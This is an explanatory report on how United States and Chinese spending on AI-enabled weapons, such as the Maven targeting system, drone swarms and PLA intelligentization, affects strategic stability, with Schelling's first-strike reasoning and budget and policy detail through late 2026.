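# United States and Chinese investment in AI-enabled weapons and its effect on strategic stability

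## What AI-enabled weapons and strategic stability are

AI-enabled weapons are weapons, and systems that find targets or direct weapons, that rely partly on machine learning or comparable software. They include drones that can keep following a truck after losing their radio link, and headquarters software that suggests targets. The United States and China spend more on such systems than anyone else, and each regards the other as its main competitor. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, notes that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly pressed for faster "intelligentization". This means that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, is to adopt a way of fighting in which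 AI and autonomous systems are central.

American nuclear strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in the late 1950s. Two armed rivals have strategic stability when neither has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more arms. Whether AI weapons make a war between the United States and China more likely depends mostly on how they affect those incentives.

### Four uses of AI in weapons

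The simplest military use of AI is recognising objects in images. Software trained on labelled pictures picks out a tank or a missile launcher in drone or satellite footage, faster than a person and for more hours of the day. Ukraine's battlefield-management program, Delta, now applies AI to live drone video. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

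Other software, known as decision-support systems, sorts information and proposes targets and plans, while a person decides. The American military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence into a shared picture that staff use to choose targets. The company Scale AI has described a further stage, "agentic warfare", in which programs would draft and test whole courses of action for a commander.

AI can also steer a weapon in the last seconds of its flight. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. In earlier versions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a human piloted most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even without a data link. This is useful because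 most drones depend on a continuous connection to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can break.

AI can also coordinate many drones at once. CSIS estimates that in Ukraine it takes three to six people to hit a single target with a single first-person-view drone, so a force that wants to fly thousands of drones soon runs out of people. Anduril, an American defence company, links its Altius drones through software named Lattice, which lets them track targets and divide up the work of finding and attacking them under what the company calls "the command of a single human operator".

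Real systems combine these uses. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups. Software on each drone could keep it on course after the signal dropped, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and set off the charge on impact.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Not every weapon that uses AI is autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use nothing that people now call AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters without anyone picking out the individual radar. American policy therefore classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing the target rather than by the sophistication of the software. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated,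 "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, as long as they would attack if the operator did nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. A specific group could be one particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

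These definitions date from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the definitions may have changed.

A decision-support system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon for two reasons. First, the Department of Defense directive applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as a program that only displays a ranked list of targets to an officer. Second, even if the program feeds a missile battery directly, the officer who approves each target is the operator who selects it, so the battery counts as semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for that choice. An officer who approved a hundred proposals in fifteen minutes, or one every nine seconds, would still count as having selected the targets, although in practice the software would have done most of the choosing.

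The Pentagon has a safeguard that might cover this. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Nine seconds might fail that test, but nobody can be sure because, as Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. The United States also has no rule that a human must stay "in the loop", and Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders keep citing one.

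CSIS argues that the definition should cover targeting software because the directive's test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike can meet that test as well as any drone. The argument is persuasive for software that acts without approval. It does little about the officer who has nine seconds to decide, because the proposed definition also applies only where no human operator intervenes. A rule for that case would have to address time, or the number of decisions one person may make in an hour.

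Sources disagree about how close any country has come to full autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target alone. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone with such end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the reason for the confusion is that autonomy can be a setting. Anduril markets the Altius as able to fly an entire mission with an operator only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A rival cannot tell from a photograph of the drone which setting would be used in a war, and may well assume it would be the more autonomous one.

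### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had turned to nuclear strategy, examined in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side grows more afraid because the other is afraid. The familiar illustration is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Schelling wanted to know whether two perfectly rational players could be caught in this way without malice on either side.

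A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a government rates the harm from absorbing the other side's first strike at 100 and the harm from peace at 0. It rates striking first at 60, since the victim hits back with whatever survives. If *p* is the chance that the other side is about to attack, the expected harm is 100 × *p* from waiting and 60 from striking. A government that simply minimises expected harm therefore strikes only if *p* is above 60%. That threshold is high enough that even a badly frightened government would probably wait.

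If new weapons make a first strike so effective that little retaliation follows, the loss from striking first falls to 20, and the threshold for doing so drops to 20%. This happens even though neither government has become more aggressive and both still prefer peace to any kind of war.

Suppose each side puts the chance of attack at 25%. Under the old numbers, both wait, and each is reassured because it can work out that an equally worried opponent would wait too. Under the new numbers, a 25% chance is enough to justify a strike. Each side can work out that the other has reached the same point, so 25% is far too low an estimate. This reciprocal reasoning strengthens the case for striking first the longer either side continues it.

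In general, the threshold is a side's loss if it strikes first divided by its loss if it absorbs a strike, and weapons can change either figure. If better defences or hiding places cut the loss from absorbing a strike from 100 to 75, while the loss from striking first stays at 60, the threshold rises to 80%. In this model, the effect of a new military technology depends on whether it helps the side that strikes first more than the side that waits, so the model gives no reason to think that such technology is dangerous in itself.

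The model leaves out the losses a government usually suffers by holding back in a crisis, even if it isn't attacked. If it expects to lose something worth 30, such as an ally or a disputed island, it will strike when *p* reaches about 43% instead of 60%. The model also omits simultaneous attacks and the many things a frightened government can do short of war, such as dispersing its missiles or calling the other side. It treats *p* as known, but in reality people guess it from ambiguous warnings. They also have to guess the loss from striking first. A leader whose staff promise that a new targeting system has reduced that loss to 20 may find out afterwards that it was 60 all along, and the belief is destabilizing whether or not the system works. Leaders facing nuclear war may not weigh expected losses at all, and some would refuse to strike at any value of *p*.

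### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

If fear can cause a war that neither side wants, enemies can gain from reassuring each other. In a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) argued for looking beyond disarmament to "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this into a general theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), adding the aim of reducing the political and economic cost of preparing for war.

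Strategic stability has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side is tempted to strike first during a confrontation. It depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missiles on submarines at sea help deter a first strike because the attacker cannot find them all. Arms-race stability means that neither side is tempted to build more weapons in response to the other's buildup. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount how the United States and the Soviet Union kept seeking an edge with more warheads on each missile and better defences, until the resulting instability pushed them into arms control.

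Equal arsenals do not guarantee stability. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, a later edition of a 1960 book, pointed out that worry about surprise attack can be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles, where disarmers would usually want fewer. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and that a country thinks it needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. If each side has 150 missiles, an all-out first strike leaves the victim with about 75. If each side has 400, it leaves about 200. The two sides are equal in both cases, but they are safer in a crisis with the larger arsenals. Larger arsenals also cost more, and building them may set off an arms race, so crisis stability and arms-race stability can conflict.

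Deterrence means convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. In the 1950s many people thought that deterrence followed automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Albert Wohlstetter wrote for RAND in 1958, lists Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron and Henry Kissinger among those who believed this. Wohlstetter disagreed, because a country can retaliate only with weapons that survive the attack. Worse, vulnerable missiles give a rival a reason to destroy them early, because they threaten it with terrible harm. Their owner, knowing this, has a reason to launch them before it loses them.

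Strategic stability is also different from peace. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in wars around the world while the nuclear balance between them held. Two states can also have a fragile peace, in which they go years without fighting but each fears a disarming strike by the other.

### American and Chinese meanings

American writers mostly use "strategic stability" in the sense just given, which is about weapons and the incentives they create. Chinese writers often use the term more broadly. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a 2016 collection edited by Li Bin and Tong Zhao, is a common starting point in English. It includes the view that the term covers the whole relationship between major powers, including politics. That same year, the Chinese and Russian presidents signed a joint statement rejecting a purely military and nuclear definition. Their definition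 included restraint in the use of force and respect for other states' interests.

Qi, who teaches at Peking University, uses both senses of strategic stability. The core argument is one Schelling would recognize: if AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, the weaker side may face a "use it or lose it" choice. But Qi also counts floods of fake video and news aimed at the rival's public as a possible shock to strategic stability, even if they don't affect any missiles. One scholar's essay is limited evidence of what Beijing means by the term, but it is consistent with the 2016 statement.

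Because of this difference, two delegations could agree to hold talks on strategic stability and arrive with different agendas. American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, affect stability in the American sense only if they change who would gain by striking first or provoke an arms build-up. In the wider sense, they can damage stability simply by souring relations.

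### How AI weapons might alter stability

Even in the narrower sense, AI could affect stability in several ways. It might shift conventional strength, so that one side believes it could win a quick war without nuclear weapons, or the other believes it could reliably stop one. It might threaten the survival of nuclear forces by helping to find the submarines and mobile launchers that a second strike depends on. It might speed up fighting until leaders have too little time to check what has happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists shorter decision times among the conditions that recur across its paths to catastrophe. AI might also distort nuclear decisions if faulty software shapes the warnings and advice leaders receive, even if they still give the order themselves. And it might feed an arms race in which each government buys more because it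 fears the other's purchases, and both, in Qi's phrase, "win the race but lose security".

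## What the United States is buying

The United States has worked on AI-enabled weapons for more than a decade, with better results in software than in drones. By late 2026 its forces were widely using a targeting program and flight-testing two uncrewed fighter designs. The Pentagon had also asked Congress for about $100 billion for drones and computing, but Congress had not granted most of it.

### From the Third Offset to Replicator

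In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the programme that became known as the Third Offset. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological advantage intended to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. The first was the nuclear arsenal of the 1950s, and the second was the stealth aircraft and precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, so Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked for a new advantage in AI and robotics, especially in teams of people and machines.

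Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the project trained software to pick out vehicles and people in the footage. Google supplied some of the early image recognition, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor.

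In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the program over two years, and the systems it chose included the Switchblade 600 and Altius drones. By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received only hundreds of drones.

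Late in 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator's work. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, instead says Replicator moved to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led body for defence against small drones. That probably refers to Replicator's second phase, which focused on shooting down drones.

### How Maven proposes a target

The Maven Smart System has grown well beyond the video project. It takes in satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals, written intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units. These arrive in different formats, so the software first converts them and puts them on one map, each with a time and place.

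Image-recognition models then search the pictures and mark possible objects with a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. If a radar track and a radio signal come from the same spot at the same time, the system can combine them with the picture into a single object. An analyst checks the result and nominates it if it looks like a legitimate target. The nomination moves across a shared electronic board as staff confirm the identification, consider the risk to civilians and seek approval. Meanwhile, the software compares the aircraft, artillery and munitions within reach and suggests which to use. If a commander approves the strike, the order goes out, and new pictures show whether it worked.

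As a decision-support system, Maven mainly saves labour. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to handle targeting with about 20 people, work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The difference is too large to dismiss, although an exercise is easier than a war and the two headquarters did not do identical jobs.

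Maven was less accurate than the corps's analysts, at least at first. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that the analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and under 30% in snow. The models have surely improved since then. But Manson also quoted an operator who could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds per target, which is little time to catch the software's mistakes.

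In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Until then it had depended on shorter-term arrangements that new leaders could easily have dropped. American forces used Maven that year in the war against Iran.

### Uncrewed fighters and mixed groups of drones

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry missiles, sensors or jamming equipment. General Atomics and Anduril have each built a prototype. The pilot of the crewed fighter gives the uncrewed jet a task, such as searching an area of sky, and software flies the jet to carry it out. The Air Force buys this software separately from the airframe and requires it to fit a common government standard, so the service can replace one company's software without replacing the aircraft.

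DAWG has a harder problem, because it wants to direct aerial drones, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles from many manufacturers as one force, and each usually comes with its own control station. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) requested $4.5 billion for what it calls collaborative autonomy, the software and interfaces that would let such systems work together. One element is "intent-based tasking", in which software divides a commander's order into jobs for each vehicle. For example, a commander might order a group to watch a strait and report any ship that enters. The software would send a boat with radar to one end and an aerial drone with a camera to the other, and reassign the work if it lost one of them. In January 2026 DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit, the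 Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns plain-language orders into instructions for the vehicles.

Jamming makes this difficult. When the links fail, each drone has to continue with the last plan it received, and the plans may no longer match. Orders to attack also raise the earlier problem of definition, because a group told to stop every landing craft in an area, rather than sink one particular ship, would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

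The Pentagon is also buying simpler machines in bulk. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Drone Dominance programme aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Many of these drones need little AI, so their number is a poor guide to the number of AI-enabled weapons.

### Government-owned computing

The largest AI item in the 2027 request is $46 billion for a shared computing system. Pentagon offices have been separately buying the clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) needed to train and run large models, an arrangement the Department of War calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The new system would have a central core for training models, regional centres beside the main military headquarters in the United States and abroad, and computers in shipping containers that could move with the troops. The containers would still work if an enemy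 cut the satellite link to a distant data centre.

The plan pays for some sites that contractors own and run, as well as government-owned ones. The processors could also be used to draft intelligence reports or predict when an engine will fail, so not all of the $46 billion is weapons spending.

### The 2027 request

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. About $1.1 trillion was regular funding, which Congress debates every year in a defence policy bill, which authorises programmes and sets rules for them, and an appropriations bill, which provides the money. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget measure by simple majority.

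DAWG's request rose about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Only about $1 billion of that was in the regular request. The other $53.6 billion was reconciliation money under the heading "Drone Dominance", which the Department of War divided into five parts.

| Part of the request | $ billion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, sea, undersea and land |
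| Counter-drone defence | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of containers to supply drones under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and interfaces for directing drones together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises and maintenance |

Less than a third of the money would therefore buy drones, and more than a quarter would buy defenses against them. The department also describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with a single year's $225.9 million exaggerates the growth.

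The request for AI and joint command systems was $58.5 billion, including the $46 billion for computing. Adding DAWG's $54.6 billion gives $113.1 billion, but this total may count some money twice. The computing and Drone Dominance requests are separate budget lines and do not overlap, so any overlap must be in the other $12.5 billion of the AI request, which could include some of DAWG's software. The combined request was therefore between $100.6 billion and $113.1 billion.

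Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April that reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility about when to commit the money. That is a reasonable case for paying for a data centre this way, but a weaker one for a fleet of expendable drones, which needs new drones, spare parts and trained operators every year.

The Senate Appropriations Committee made a similar objection in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It complained that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier round of reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. It also pointed out that when Congress misses its budget deadline and temporarily extends existing funding, the extension does not cover programmes that rely on reconciliation. Susan Collins, the committee's chair, called the approach "a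 terrible risk", and Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reports that a second such bill has poor prospects.

### What Congress did with it

Congress was much more generous to the uncrewed fighters, whose funding was in the regular request, than to DAWG. The Pentagon asked for $2.58 billion for these Collaborative Combat Aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed authorising the full amount, its House counterpart proposed authorising $2.44 billion, and House appropriators proposed $2.54 billion.

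The House Appropriations Committee backed $1 billion for DAWG, roughly the amount requested through regular appropriations, and another $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force. Defense One (2026) reported in August that DAWG's $54.6 billion was among the largest sums at risk if the reconciliation plan failed.

The Senate's November draft provides more, though still far less than the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG that the committee would spread across the military services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total is about $4 billion, or 7% of the full request for DAWG.

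The senators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular bill, including $40.6 billion of the $43.4 billion the administration had sought for multi-year missile contracts. They preferred missiles with existing production lines to a drone force that has yet to take shape. But even $3 billion would be 13 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

On 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, the committee released the draft, which is not law, for its members to amend.

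The two armed services committees published their negotiated defence policy bill on 8 December. It authorises $1.141 trillion (The Defense Post, *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits*, 2026) but excludes the $350 billion in reconciliation money (Carter, *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, 2026). Most of the drone and computing requests therefore still need a separate law.

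The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, includes several provisions on drones. They cover a framework for getting certain small drones to work together, corridors for testing and training with them, autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats, and a required plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee's short summary of the bill, mentions accelerating autonomous systems but gives no dollar amount for them.

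### The push for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in January 2026. It required the department to give its staff the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and it started seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI, and another develops AI agents for battle management. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than using models that do not always behave as intended. The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add restrictions of their own.

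In June, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 added to the pressure to move quickly, but it also ordered the update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The command is meant to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its target date is 1 October 2027.

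In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed letting the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The House committee's bill had no such provision. Combatant commands are the senior headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular type of mission, such as special operations. A drone command could give DAWG's software a regular customer and train people to use it, but it could also isolate drones from the ships and infantry units that need them.

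### Reviews under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them twice. In the first review, before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. They check whether the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and whether the weapon can keep to the area and time its commander has set. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions.

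The second review comes before the weapon reaches troops, and the acquisition chief takes the research chief's place in it. By then the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and shown that it resists tampering and that operators can understand it. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles arriving too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 policy act now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected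 duration.

Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said in May 2026 that the directive was not designed for the present pace. The reviews suit a missile that stays much the same for ten years better than software that changes every month. A new model may behave differently from the one that passed the test, but repeating the whole process for each update would leave troops with old software. This is a reason to speed up testing, but not necessarily to reduce it.

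The 90 days that NSPM-11 allowed for a revision ran out by the end of September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Members of Congress wanted a revision of the directive to go further. The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending it to mission planning and target selection, which would cover software like Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had added a provision to the Senate bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The bill would also have the Pentagon study whether reliance on AI erodes soldiers' own skills. Liang still judged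 that the Senate text largely supports wider military use of AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys access to leading AI models from a few companies instead of building its own. In early 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, refused its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control. Pentagon officials argued that the law and their own policies already set the limits, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

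Anthropic's disagreement with the government was substantive because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" includes an autonomous weapon that has passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government applies to itself.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. According to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), this raised the possibility that the government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as something the military must have and the second as something it must avoid.

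Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states. The label shuts the company out of defence work and can push other contractors to drop its products. That mattered for Maven, which was reportedly running Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

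The government had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the company's court challenges to them had opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court, reviewing the other designation, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

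The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that keeps updating a model after selling it to the military. A supplier might change how the model responds to certain orders, or withdraw it, during a war. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). With its own data centres under the $46 billion computing plan, the Pentagon could keep running a model after a dispute with its maker, if the contract allowed it, but it would still need that company or a competitor to supply the next one.

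## What China is building

China does not publish detailed budget requests like the Pentagon's, so outsiders have to infer its programme from speeches, military journals, parades, state television and thousands of small procurement notices. These sources are good evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, but they don't reliably show what it has in service.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization gave armies tanks, aircraft and ships. "Informatization" linked them through networks, so that a radar on one ship could guide a missile from another. "Intelligentization" adds AI to interpret the data those networks carry and to speed up decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that war was becoming informatized and that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. It also admitted that the PLA had not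 yet finished mechanizing.

The PLA wants AI partly because its doctrine calls for paralysing an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and headquarters that let the opponent's forces work together. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA expects AI to help find those weak points and direct strikes against them.

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) quotes these words from the state news agency Xinhua. The quoted instruction has no deadline or budget.

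In August two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, described what officers might do with such a system. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report on them. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to draw up the best plan and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu also argues that China can gain fairly large strategic advantages from fairly small investments. In the other article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) are more cautious and describe software that helps commanders process information and develop their own plans.

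On 12 November, PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, published *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems become intelligent"), a forecast by three authors, on China Military Online (中国军网). It predicts that the PLA will first add AI to existing units without reorganising them, which would improve some tasks and let people learn how far to trust the software. Once AI is common enough, the PLA would flatten its command structure and let machines make some decisions. Eventually, the whole force would learn and adapt while fighting.

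The paper proposes that commanders spend less time approving individual actions and more time writing rules in advance. The rules would set out when a unit may fire and how far its authority extends, and many "micro-decision centres" would then act on them at once. People would move from approving each step ("in the loop") to supervising ("on the loop"), and perhaps eventually to being "outside the loop". Under the American definition, a weapon that selected and attacked targets with people on or outside the loop would be autonomous.

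The same article lists many dangers. An opaque model could misjudge a situation without anyone noticing, and one hacked or deceived component could bring down the rest of a tightly connected force. Highly autonomous offensive weapons could also make conflict more likely to start and undermine strategic stability. The article's proposed remedies include human checkpoints and an automatic handover to people whenever the software has low confidence in its answer. It also calls for ultimate human control, which is hard to reconcile with a person outside the loop. Because the military controls the newspaper that published it, the article is a guide to acceptable opinion, but it is not a procurement order.

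### What the PLA asks companies for

Procurement notices are closer to actual spending. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection, and used the model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset and consulted the original Chinese. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data storage and virtual reality, but mostly left robots, vehicles and chips for later papers.

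Many of the requests were for decision-support systems. Some PLA units wanted software to predict unrest or political tension from news and social media, and others wanted help with allocating resources or planning operations. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. CSET's researchers think such software appeals to the PLA partly because its leaders distrust the judgement of their own officers.

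Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA wanted to track ships by combining data from different sensors, and to recognise submarines from sonar recordings. It also wanted algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit and orientation. Probasco and colleagues see a pattern of trying to offset American strengths, especially in submarines and satellites.

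Other requests had less to do with weapons. One unit wanted a deepfake system that could swap faces in videos, with a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted a platform for tracing hackers and luring them into decoy networks.

Probasco and colleagues don't say how many notices fall into each category. They thought a count might mislead, because some notices were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the "numerous requests" for finding American ships and submarines number thirty or three hundred. Other researchers would also struggle to check the pattern, because the notices are no longer online and Probasco's team withheld references to individual documents.

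Open notices also leave out classified work, and CSET found no requests for major weapons among them. They do not show whether suppliers delivered anything that worked. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail. It probably advertised such sensitive work publicly to reach companies that had never sold to the military.

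### Who wins the contracts

Reaching those companies is a main purpose of military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi has made it central to his defence policy. The government wants civilian technology for the PLA and more competition for the state-owned companies that have long dominated Chinese arms production.

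*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) tested how far that fusion had gone by examining 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 winners and focused on the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions.

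State firms won $242.9 million in contracts whose notices gave a price, compared with $100.8 million for companies without declared state ownership and $43.4 million for research institutions. The average state contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for either other group. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful company outside the state sector, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a decision-support system.

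Universities well beyond the seven that have traditionally served the defence industry also took part. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low risk for military links, won five contracts, including one for software to help uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings.

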